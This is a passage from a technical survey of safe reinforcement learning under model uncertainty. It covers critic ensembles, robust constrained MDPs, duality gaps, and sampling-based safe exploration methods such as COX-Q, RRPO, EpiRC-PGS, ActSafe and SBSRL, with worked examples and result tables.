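Bethell and colleagues checked the gradients by comparing each critic's map of costs with the true map on CarGoal2, a driving task. The mean squared error of the gradient was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative critic and 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic. On this task at least, conservative training made the gradients less accurate, while weighting by uncertainty made them more accurate than the ordinary critic's. The next table lists reward and cost for each critic.

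| Task (budget) | Ordinary: reward | cost | Conservative: reward | cost | Uncertain: reward | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 | 1.02 | 6.56 | 1.03 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 | 5.65 | 8.65 | 5.28 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 | 5.96 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 | 4.04 | 6.45 | 6.49 | 7.69 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 | 3.18 | −1.53 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.20 |
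| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 | 0.32 | 4.13 | 2.71 | 3.76 | 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic had the highest reward of the three critics on four tasks, but its average cost also exceeded the budget on four tasks. The headline reduction of about 40% in safety violations matches the CarButton1 result, which compares it with an agent that had no cost constraint. Both other critics had slightly lower costs on that task.

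The link between flat gradients and poor policies is also weaker than the theory suggests. On CarGoal2, the conservative critic had more than three times the gradient error of the ordinary critic, yet the policy trained with it earned more reward at a lower cost. That policy also earned more reward on three other tasks. Bethell and colleagues expect the most damage when $\lambda$ is high, because the critic may then mark almost every action as unsafe.

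### Optimistic bounds for exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which uses both ends of the confidence band $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ across several quantile critics. Like ORAC, it explores optimistically, using the upper bound for reward and the lower bound for tail cost. In navigation tasks, it trains the policy and the multiplier using a pessimistic upper bound on cost.

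COX-Q adds two restrictions to limit the cost of exploration. Where the predicted cost is over budget, it may explore only in directions that improve both the optimistic reward and the optimistic cost. It also shortens each exploratory change so that the mean predicted cost $\bar Q_C$ stays within the budget $d$. If that cost rises at a rate $s > 0$ along the chosen direction, the longest permitted step is

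$$\eta^* = \min\Bigl( \eta,\; \frac{d - \bar Q_C}{s} \Bigr) ,$$

where $\eta$ is the usual limit. If the current action is already over budget and $s$ is positive, the step is zero.

Li and colleagues tested this in simulated traffic. Colliding, leaving the road or seriously violating a rule has a cost of 10, and the cost limit is 0.01. The table shows collisions in 2,000 test episodes per traffic situation, and the last two columns give totals for all three situations. CAL is an earlier algorithm with conservative cost estimates, and this version of ORAC uses the same critics as COX-Q.

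| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Timeouts in tests | Collisions and off-road events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | 194 | 33 | 55 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had less than half as many accidents as ORAC during training, and its low collision count was not the result of failing to finish. But each method had only one training run per situation, so differences such as 12 versus 18 collisions may be due to chance. COX-Q also far exceeded the limit. Without discounting, a limit of 0.01 allows one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes, and COX-Q had between 7 and 52.

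In speed-limit tasks with ten runs each, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below budget for most of training. The new exploration rule made little difference in navigation tasks, where the critics underestimated costs early in training because costly events were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that this bias was the main bottleneck. The step-length rule assumes that $\bar Q_C$ is accurate, so it cannot protect an agent whose critics share the same error.

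### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Suppose the five models had predicted costs of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.4, but the true cost was 48. The policy would meet the budget of 25 under the mean, the maximum and CVaR at any level, and even under the mean plus nine standard deviations. No rule for combining the predictions can detect an error that all the models share, because disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between them.

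Critics in an ensemble are likely to share errors, since they usually learn from the same data with the same type of network. BCPPO's five critics also learn from the same target, the observed cost plus one value network's estimate of later costs, so an error in that estimate reaches all five. COX-Q's critics are linked even more closely, because each learns from a pooled set of all the critics' quantiles. The pooled targets push all critics in similar directions, which may suppress disagreement about unfamiliar situations, where the agent needs it most. Li and colleagues name the reliability of the uncertainty estimate as their method's major limitation.

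Policy training makes errors that the critics share more dangerous. A policy that maximises reward under a cost limit tends to choose actions whose cost the critics underestimate, and Li and colleagues note that the multiplier objective favours such underestimates. Good average accuracy on stored data is therefore weak evidence that the critics are accurate for the actions the trained policy will choose.

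Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement among critics responds to missing data. For 15 fixed policies, they deleted one region from the training data, retrained the critics and measured how well disagreement picked out the deleted region. They used the AUC, the probability that a random sample from the region shows more disagreement than a random sample from elsewhere. It was 0.10 to 0.17 higher than for control ensembles. Disagreement therefore carries information about gaps in the data, but they caution that critics can also agree because they share a bias, or disagree because of harmless instability.

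Löhr and colleagues' tests on image classifiers show that the same uncertainty estimator can work well in one domain and rank images almost backwards in another. An ensemble of ten networks trained on everyday photographs distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, with AUC values between 0.91 and 0.97, depending on the type of image. An ensemble of ten networks trained on pictures of blood cells reached only 0.04 on breast scans, which means that in about 96% of comparisons it was more uncertain about a blood cell than about a breast scan.

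One remedy is to measure familiarity directly. Löhr and colleagues' own method compares each new input with the training data and widens the plausible set when few similar examples exist. It scored 0.98 on the breast scans, but it relies on a network's internal representation to measure similarity, which they name as a limitation. Li and colleagues suggest giving each critic a fixed random component that training cannot remove, so that the critics' estimates keep differing where no data correct them. This too would help on the wet ramp only if the networks treated the ramp as unfamiliar. After 20 clean crossings they may not, and the agent then needs an explicit prior that still allows for a slip.

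## What changes when the limit must hold under the worst plausible model?

An agent with a set of plausible models can require its policy to stay within budget under every one of them, so "worst case" here means the worst model in the set.

The usual formulation is the robust constrained Markov decision process. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the plausible set, which this literature calls the uncertainty set, and let the costs $C_1, \dots, C_I$ have budgets $d_1, \dots, d_I$. The policy must solve

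$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[C_i] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i .$$

The worst plausible model is chosen separately for the reward and for each cost. Each constraint still limits an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it despite rare, large costs. After 200 crossings of the wet ramp without a slip, the highest plausible mean cost is about 3, well within the budget of 25, even though each slip incurs a cost of 200.

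### Rectangular sets

Checking even one fixed policy requires finding the model in the set that gives the policy its highest cost. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, even approximately, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP.

The standard remedy is to restrict the shape of the set. Imagine an opponent called nature who picks the model. The set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if nature can choose the next-state probabilities separately for each state and action:

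$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a} .$$

Nature's choice in one state then never restricts its choice in another, and the worst-case cost splits into steps again:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Bigl[ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Bigr] .$$

Each pass of this recursion multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. A similar recursion finds the best policy for a problem without constraints, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this takes polynomial time if the set is also convex.

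The inner maximum is easy to compute for common uncertainty sets. Suppose three possible next states have future costs of 0, 10 and 100 and estimated probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected future cost is 12. If the absolute changes in probability may add up to at most 0.2, the worst case shifts 0.1 of probability from the state with cost 0 to the state with cost 100, and the expected cost rises to 22.

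Choosing the worst case separately for each part of the model can make the constraint far too pessimistic. Suppose a robot must cross two ramps, and exactly one is wet, but it is not known which. The robot slips 20% of the time on a wet ramp and never on a dry one, and each slip costs 100. The expected cost is 20 under both plausible models. A rectangular set that allows either ramp to be wet must also allow both to be wet, which gives an expected cost of 40. With a budget of 25, the constraint would rule out the route even though it is within budget under both plausible models. With ten ramps and one wet, the expected cost would still be 20, but the worst case in the rectangular set would be 200.

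Looser assumptions reduce this pessimism:

- An $s$-rectangular set makes nature choose jointly for all actions in a state.
- An $r$-rectangular set builds all transitions from a few shared factors, and nature chooses each factor once. If "wet surface" is one factor, every wet ramp has the same slip rate.
- A $k$-rectangular set, which *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes, limits the number of deviations to $k$. With $k = 1$, only one of the two ramps could be wet.

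Kitamura and colleagues confirm that $s$- and $r$-rectangular sets still allow efficient computation, as long as the problem has no constraints.

### Two worst models and one multiplier

In an ordinary CMDP, the multiplier method maximises the expected total of one combined reward, $r - \lambda c$, under one model. The robust version of its objective is

$$\min_{P} J_R(\pi, P) - \lambda \Bigl( \max_{P'} J_C(\pi, P') - d \Bigr) ,$$

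where $P$ and $P'$ can differ. A sticky floor may be worst for a robot's delivery times and a slippery floor worst for its collisions, and no floor is both. The expression is then not the expected total of any combined reward under any one model, so the recursion above cannot compute it.

The multiplier method also relies on strong duality. The original problem fixes the policy before choosing the multiplier, and the dual problem reverses that order. The dual value is never lower than the original value, and strong duality means that the difference between them, the duality gap, is zero. This holds in a CMDP under mild conditions because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the same occupancy measure.

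Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a counterexample for the robust problem in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. We can think of its two states as work and inspection. Each step at work earns a reward of 1, and each step at inspection counts 1 towards a required safety minimum (equivalent to a cost limit with the sign reversed). From inspection, the agent always returns to work. At work, one action always keeps the agent there, and the other leads to inspection with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5.

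Let $x$ be the probability that the policy chooses the second action. The reward is lowest when inspections happen often ($p = 0.25$), and the inspection total is lowest when they happen seldom ($p = 0.75$). Solving for the discounted totals gives

$$\text{worst-case reward} = \frac{16}{8 + 3x}, \qquad \text{worst-case inspections} = \frac{2x}{8 + x} .$$

Suppose the requirement is 0.1. The last column of the table gives the reward plus $\lambda$ times the surplus over the requirement, with $\lambda = 27/11 \approx 2.45$.

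| $x$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case inspections | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 8/19 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best policy that meets the requirement is $x = 8/19$, with a reward of $19/11 \approx 1.727$. No multiplier makes this policy maximize the combined objective. The objective is highest when the agent never seeks an inspection if the multiplier is below $27/11$, and when the agent always seeks one if the multiplier is above $27/11$. The dual value is $193/110 \approx 1.755$, so the duality gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027. If $p$ were known, the two totals would always add up to 2, all policies would tie at $\lambda = 1$, and the gap would be zero.

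Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1. That cannot be right, because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. However, their formulas give the values above for a requirement of 0.1.

A multiplier method can lose more performance than the small gap suggests. If it fully optimises the policy at each step, it would swing between never seeking inspections and always seeking them. Only one of those two policies meets the requirement, and it earns 16% less than the best policy.

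### Does the gap matter?

The gap depends on which policies the agent may use. Ma and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for a different class of policies. In the two-state example, the gap closes if the agent can choose at random, at the start of each episode, whether to seek inspections throughout it, with probability 0.45, or never seek them. Its worst-case inspection total is then $0.45 \times 2/9 = 0.1$, and its worst-case reward is 1.755, which equals the dual value.

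The coin closes the gap by relying on the average across episodes. The agent makes no inspections in 55% of episodes, which would be unlikely to satisfy an operator who wanted some inspection in every episode.

A duality gap also does not prove that every multiplier method must fail, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. At $\lambda = 2.48$, the policy $x = 8/19$ is a minimum of the combined objective, so gradient ascent moves away from it. Subtracting 2.5 times the squared distance from the requirement makes the same point the maximum. A method with such a penalty could settle on the right policy despite the gap in the original dual.

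Even without a gap, training can also stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs problems with just two models in which a change of policy lowers one worst-case cost under the first model and raises another under the second. The two gradients cancel, so training stops. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, a total cost cannot exceed 100, and the combined objective at that policy can be at least 18.6 worse than the best value.

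### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Ma and colleagues respond by dropping the multiplier. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), works on one requirement at a time and treats the reward as another requirement, with a threshold $d_0$ that moves. Each round has these steps:

1. Estimate the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of every constraint, each under its own worst model.
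2. If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance $\delta$, update the policy to improve that constraint alone.
3. If the constraints hold but the reward is more than $\delta$ below $d_0$, update the policy to improve the reward alone.
4. If everything is within tolerance, store the policy and set $d_0$ to its reward.

As printed, the fourth step leaves the policy unchanged, so the next round would end with the same policy. An implementation presumably has to raise the threshold slightly or add a reward update to keep improving the policy.

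After $T$ rounds, the theory bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation by a term of order $1/\sqrt{T} + c$. Here $c$ is the diameter of the plausible set, the largest amount of probability by which two of its models can differ for any state and action. In the two-state example, $c = 0.5$. More training shrinks $1/\sqrt{T}$ but not $c$, so the guarantee is weaker when the agent is more uncertain about the model.

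The first version of the theorem had no $c$ term. Ma and colleagues added it after a discussion during public review exposed an error in the proof. They also acknowledge that an algorithm that ignores model uncertainty should have a bound of the same form, so the theorem does not show that RRPO is safer than such an algorithm.

The main RRPO experiment used a 4-by-6 grid with a short path beside obstacles and a longer path away from them. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid added a cost of 1, and the limit on the discounted total cost was 0.2. Moves never failed in training but could slip in the test. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO, the non-robust algorithm on which it builds, learned the short one. This shows the value of planning for several models but not of avoiding a multiplier, because the comparison included no robust multiplier method.

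### The epigraph form and its withdrawn guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues took another route in their 2024 paper. The epigraph form of an optimisation problem turns the objective into a constraint and searches for the best target that is still attainable. For a reward target $y$ and one cost, it asks how far the best policy falls short:

$$F(y) = \min_\pi \max \Bigl\{ y - \min_P J_R(\pi,P), \;\; \max_P J_C(\pi,P) - d \Bigr\} .$$

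If $F(y) \le 0$, some policy reaches the target $y$ and meets the constraint. Since $F$ never decreases as $y$ rises, a bisection search can find the highest attainable target. In the two-state example, the reward lies between 0 and 2, so the search starts at 1. That target is attainable, and so is the next, 1.5. The target 1.75 is not, because a worst-case reward that high allows only 0.091 inspections. The search then tries 1.625 and converges to about 1.727, halving the interval each time.

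For each target, an inner loop has to find the policy that minimises the larger shortfall. It identifies the requirement with the larger shortfall, finds the worst model for that requirement, and takes a gradient step for the requirement under that model. The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, never adds gradients from different models, so they cannot cancel and leave it stuck, as they can with the multiplier method.

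The 2024 paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained problem. An erratum now withdraws that result. The bisection is sound, but the inner loop can get stuck. In their 2026 paper, Kitamura and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and two models. Always choosing the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always choosing the first. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent that starts there stays within a few step sizes of it.

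They also prove that, even with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints. The difficulty is therefore not specific to gradient methods. Taking the maximum over several costs adds a worst-case choice that is not rectangular, because one cost function must be chosen for the whole episode rather than separately for each state.

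Feasibility is easy to check with only one constraint, because the recursion finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost and the agent compares that cost with the budget. It is hard to check with several constraints, because the policy that is safest for one cost may violate the limit on another.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds near-optimal policies if episodes can start in any state and one of two conditions holds. Either every policy has a unique worst transition model, or one of each policy's worst models gives the highest future cost for every state and action at once. A constrained problem can easily break both conditions, because two costs can have different worst models.

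Hardness concerns the most difficult problems, but EpiRC-PGS did well on random ones. The 2024 experiments had five constraints and three kinds of plausible set: five random models, a rectangular set around one model, and a single known model. In results averaged over ten random seeds, EpiRC-PGS quickly found a policy that met the constraints at a low cost in all three settings. The multiplier method found no such policy with the rectangular set, and averaging its successive policies failed with the five random models. The erratum does not affect these measurements, but EpiRC-PGS is no longer guaranteed to succeed on other problems.

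### Training an adversarial model

The remaining methods keep the multiplier and train nature as a second learner. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) builds on RCPG, an older algorithm that computes one worst model, for either reward or cost, and uses it for both.

In the two-state example, the worst model for reward is the one in which inspections happen often. An agent that checks its requirement under that model would choose $x = 0.14$, and its true worst-case inspection total would be 0.034, about a third of the required amount.

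Bossens instead uses the model that is worst for the combined objective $J_R - \lambda J_C$. One version, Adversarial RCPG, represents this model with a neural network that starts as a copy of the estimated model. In each training episode, the policy chooses the actions and the network draws the next states. The policy then takes a gradient step to raise the combined objective, and the network takes a gradient step to lower it. The multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts as usual. A second multiplier, which weights a penalty on the network for deviating from the estimated model, rises if the deviation is too large. The penalty is computed at randomly chosen states and actions. If it were computed at those visited in training, the network could reduce its penalty by steering episodes towards states where it had changed little.

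How much probability the network can move depends on how often the agent has tried each action. Under the formula that Bossens uses, with 25 states, four actions and 90% confidence, the network can move about 35% of the probability for an action tried 100 times, and 5% for one tried about 4,850 times.

The table shows test scores under altered dynamics. A score is the total reward minus 500 times any cost above the budget, averaged over 20 training runs. In the first task, the agent manages a shop's inventory, and in the others it crosses a small grid.

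| Test | Adversarial RCPG | Worst model for combined objective, no network | Worst model for reward | Worst model for cost | Estimated model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| Navigation 1A | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Navigation 1B | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Navigation 2A | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

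Adversarial RCPG came first or second in every test, but first in only two. Using the worst model for reward worked badly on the first navigation task, as the two-state example suggests. On the same task, the agent that ignored model uncertainty beat every robust method except Adversarial RCPG. The other robust methods never found a path to the goal, although two of them stayed within the cost limit. Bossens explains that these methods learned paths that avoid the costly cells but come no closer to the goal.

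A shared worst model makes training simpler but does not remove the duality gap, and in the two-state example it makes the gap larger. At $\lambda = 1$, a step at work and a step at inspection are worth the same, so the combined objective is 1.9 whatever the policy and the adversary do. This is the dual value, and it exceeds the true optimum by 0.173, more than six times the gap with separate worst models.

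Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add convergence guarantees to this approach. Mirror descent improves an objective while penalising changes from the previous solution. With a common choice of penalty, and leaving out a regularisation term, the policy update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\bigl(-\eta\, Q(s,a)\bigr) ,$$

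where $Q$ is the estimated future value of the combined objective, written as a cost to minimise. Actions with a low combined cost gain probability, and the step size $\eta$ controls how fast. After several policy updates, the algorithm updates the adversarial model in the same cautious manner, keeps it inside the plausible set, and then adjusts the multipliers.

When the algorithm must estimate values from samples, the error falls as $1/T^{1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many samples. The result requires a small set of plausible models and assumes exact gradients for the adversarial model. It covers reward and cost averaged over the training iterations, under the model the adversary used at each iteration. An algorithm that alternated between a safe policy and an unsafe one could satisfy this guarantee without producing a good final policy.

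The proof also assumes Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy every constraint by a positive margin. Bossens and Nitanda take this to imply a zero duality gap. The implication holds for each model separately but not for the whole set of models. In the two-state example, the policy $x = 1$ exceeds the requirement by at least 0.12 under every model, but the duality gap is still positive.

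In their first experiment, a cart had to balance a pole while keeping its average speed low. They tested every policy under 176 settings with altered dynamics, with ten training runs per method. The scores again subtract a large penalty for excess cost. "Lowest" is the average score in the worst of the 176 settings, so it measures performance under the worst tested model rather than in the worst episode. Monte Carlo mirror descent is an earlier method.

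| Method | Mean, 20,000 steps | Lowest, 20,000 steps | Mean, 200,000 steps | Lowest, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, robust | 34.3 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 12.3 |
| New method, one model | 35.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 | −17.8 |
| PPO, robust | −39.4 | −387.5 | 32.1 | −35.6 |
| PPO, one model | −23.6 | −229.3 | 32.0 | −58.2 |
| Monte Carlo mirror descent, robust | −287.7 | −419.5 | 29.1 | 21.9 |
| Monte Carlo mirror descent, one model | −259.3 | −392.5 | 29.7 | 21.6 |

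For the new method, robust training hardly changed the mean score but raised the minimum, as a worst-model constraint should. After 20,000 steps, however, the learning algorithm mattered far more than robust training. After 200,000 steps, the two Monte Carlo versions had the highest minimum scores, which were almost equal with and without robust training.

On an inventory task, robust training gave no lasting benefit. After 400,000 steps, the new method scored −838 when it trained on one model and −933 when it trained against the adversary. With a smoother multiplier update, adversarial training also scored −838. All three versions earned a positive reward before the penalty, so the negative scores mean that none kept the cost within its limit across the tests.

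## Can a finite set of sampled models stand in for the worst case?

When an agent learns on a physical robot, its half-trained policies can do damage. Safe exploration therefore requires every policy the agent runs to be safe, not only the final one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls this requirement the essential difference between safe exploration and general safe reinforcement learning.

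Suppose the next state is $x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t,a_t) + w_t$, where $f^*$ is an unknown function and $w_t$ is random noise. Before episode $n$, the data give a confidence band for $f^*$. With $\mathcal{F}_n$ for the set of functions inside the band, the agent may run a policy $\pi_n$ only if

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d .$$

The worst case here is again the worst plausible model, and $J_c$ is still the mean episode cost.

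Computing the maximum is generally intractable. The robot's state is continuous, so $\mathcal{F}_n$ contains infinitely many functions, and the agent cannot list the states to run the recursion for rectangular sets. The band is also rectangular, so an exact search would consider models as implausible as the one in which both ramps are wet.

### LAMBDA and ActSafe

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) replaces the search for a worst-case model with five random draws. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, learns a neural network that predicts a robot's future camera images, rewards and costs, and draws five versions of the network's weights from an approximate posterior. From each stored state, it simulates one trajectory under each version and uses the highest of the five cost estimates in the constraint. It also uses the highest of the five reward estimates, to encourage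 exploration.

After training, LAMBDA was the only algorithm in the comparison that met the cost limit on all six Safety Gym benchmark tasks, although it never learned to push the box in PointPush1. During training, however, it incurred about as much cost as the older algorithms. As and colleagues left safety during learning as an open question.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addressed that question. Its algorithm starts from a set of policies known to be safe and runs those whose trajectories its model is least certain about. As the data narrow the band, the agent can prove that more policies are safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within budget in every episode.

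ActSafe's proof assumes that the agent can compute the worst model exactly, but the experiments did not do this. In small problems with a Gaussian process, ActSafe simulated several trajectories, drawing each next state at random from the model's predictions, and used the highest total cost. In problems with camera images, it added $\lambda\lVert\sigma\rVert$ to the cost of each step, where $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the models in an ensemble. This gives an upper bound on the true cost if $\lambda$ is large enough, but As and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ like any other hyperparameter.

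Drawing a new model error independently at every step can badly understate the worst case. Suppose a robot's model is uncertain about sideways drift, with a standard deviation of 1 mm per step. If the true drift is 1 mm to the left at every step, the robot is 100 mm off course after 100 steps. Independent errors mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 10 mm, and the worst of 30 simulated trajectories would almost never come near 100 mm.

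ActSafe nevertheless did well in tests. With Gaussian processes, it learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without violating any constraints, whereas a version that planned with the mean model alone was unsafe. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. On the camera tasks, it committed far fewer violations than the other algorithms, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which it did not have to be safe.

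### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Luca Vignola and colleagues put the sampling into the theory as well. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, draw $M$ random functions from a Gaussian process centred on an initial model, which may come from a simulator or from earlier data. Each function is a complete model of the dynamics.
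2. Before every episode, clip each function to the current confidence band. Wherever a function leaves the band, its value moves to the band's edge.
3. Lower the budget from $d$ to $d - \Delta_\zeta$, to allow for the gap between the sampled models and reality.
4. Choose the policy that solves
$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\mu_n) \;\text{ subject to }\; J_c(\pi,f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \;\text{ for } m = 1,\dots,M, \;\text{ and }\; J_{s_n}(\pi,\mu_n) \ge d_\sigma .$$
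5. Run the policy for one episode, add the data and update the band.

Here $\mu_n$ is the mean model, $f_n^m$ is the $m$-th clipped function and $J_r$ is the expected reward. $J_{s_n}$ is the expected total uncertainty along the agent's trajectory, so the last constraint requires the agent to gather a minimum amount of information in each episode. Other methods add an exploration bonus to the reward and have to tune its weight. In SBSRL, the information constraint has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already explores enough.

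When no safe policy can gather the required information, the model is accurate for all safe policies. SBSRL then drops the information constraint and returns the policy with the highest reward under the mean model.

### One close model is enough

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true expected cost $J_c(\pi_n,f^*)$ is at most $d$ in every episode and for the final policy. The proof requires only one of the $M$ sampled models to be close to $f^*$. If $M$ is large enough, with probability at least $1-\delta$ some sampled function lies within $\zeta$ of $f^*$ in every state dimension, for all states and actions. Every confidence band also contains $f^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Clipping a function to a band that contains $f^*$ cannot move it further from $f^*$, so the close model stays within $\zeta$ of $f^*$ throughout training.

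Its expected cost differs from the true one by at most

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta \sqrt{d_x}\; \frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w} ,$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. The square of $T$ appears because an error at any of the $T$ steps can change the cost of all the steps that follow. Since the policy costs at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ under the close model, it costs at most $d$ in reality. The agent doesn't know which model is the close one, so it has to enforce the limit on all of them.

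The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian.
- The designer knows a bound $B$ on the error of the initial model. The norm that measures this error grows with both its size and its roughness.
- At least one policy meets the budget with a margin $\Delta$ larger than $\Delta_\zeta$ under every model in the initial band. This policy remains available throughout training, so the safety constraints never leave the agent without a policy to run.

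The bound $B$ has to come from prior knowledge. If the designer sets it too low, the band may exclude the true dynamics and $M$ may be too small, and both halves of the proof fail. Vignola and colleagues point out that no policy can be certified as safe without such prior knowledge.

A second theorem shows that SBSRL stops after finitely many episodes and that its final policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable policy's. A policy is reachable if a continuous series of safe policies, all with some margin to the budget, connects it to the initial safe ones. This excludes some good policies. For example, if an aircraft has to pass a mountain on the left or the right, gradually changing a left-hand route into a right-hand one would take it through the mountain.

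The tightening formula requires very accurate models. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state dimensions and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula then lowers the budget by no more than 5 only if one sampled model predicts every next state to within 0.000025 in each dimension, which is 4,000 times smaller than the noise's standard deviation.

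### How many models?

The number of samples follows from the chance that a single random function is close to the truth. Let $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ be the probability that a random function stays within $\zeta$ of the initial model everywhere, in one dimension. The exponent $\phi$, called the small-ball exponent, grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. The true dynamics may differ from the initial model by up to $B$, which lowers the probability by a factor of at most $e^{-B^2/2}$. All $d_x$ dimensions must be close at once, so the chance for one sampled model is at least

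$$p = \exp\Bigl(-d_x\bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\bigr)\Bigr) .$$

All $M$ models miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-p)} .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 1$ and $\phi = 2$, each dimension lowers the exponent by 2.5. Two dimensions give $p = e^{-5} = 0.0067$ and four give $p = e^{-10} = 0.000045$. The last column of the table shows the minimum chance, under the same bound, that only 30 samples include a close model.

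| State dimensions | Models needed for 95% | Guaranteed chance with 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 440 | 18% |
| 4 | about 66,000 | 0.14% |
| 7 | about 119 million | 0.00008% |

Raising the confidence by lowering $\delta$ to 0.005 increases $M$ by only 77%. A worse initial model has a much larger effect. With $B = 3$, the two-dimensional case needs 1.3 million models instead of 440. The exponent $\phi = 2$ is also a favorable assumption, because it means that one random function in seven stays within $\zeta$ of the initial model everywhere. If $\zeta$ has to be as small as 0.000025, $\phi$ may be much larger. At $\phi = 10$, four dimensions would require about $5 \times 10^{18}$ models.

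The formula comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), which samples models from a Gaussian process fitted to data. For a simulated pendulum with 36 data points, one unknown function and a tolerance of 0.002, 70 models were enough for 99.9% confidence, so the theorem is usable for small problems with good data.

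A simulated car that had to change lanes quickly was a harder case, with three unknown functions of its heading and steering angle. Prajapat and colleagues computed the region that the car might reach within 51 steps, using 200, 20,000 and 20 million models. More models allowed a smaller tolerance and thus a tighter region, which fitted inside the track when there were enough models. An older method that assumed the worst error separately at every step produced a region that grew exponentially and was extremely conservative after 14 steps. A sampled function avoids most of this growth because it keeps the same error whenever the car returns to the same heading and steering angle.

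### Why practice uses few models

Vignola and colleagues sampled 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. They note that the formula is a worst-case bound for a very general class of problems and that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice.

One reason is that, for safety, it is enough for one sampled model to give the chosen policy at least as high a cost as the real environment does. No model has to be accurate everywhere. Suppose the true dynamics were drawn at random from the same distribution as the samples. For a policy chosen in advance, the probability that the real environment has a higher cost than all 30 sampled models would then be 1 in 31, or about 3%. With five samples, it would be 1 in 6.

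But this argument replaces the theorem's fixed, unknown $f^*$ with a random one. It also does not account for training, which favours policies that happen to have low cost under the sampled models.

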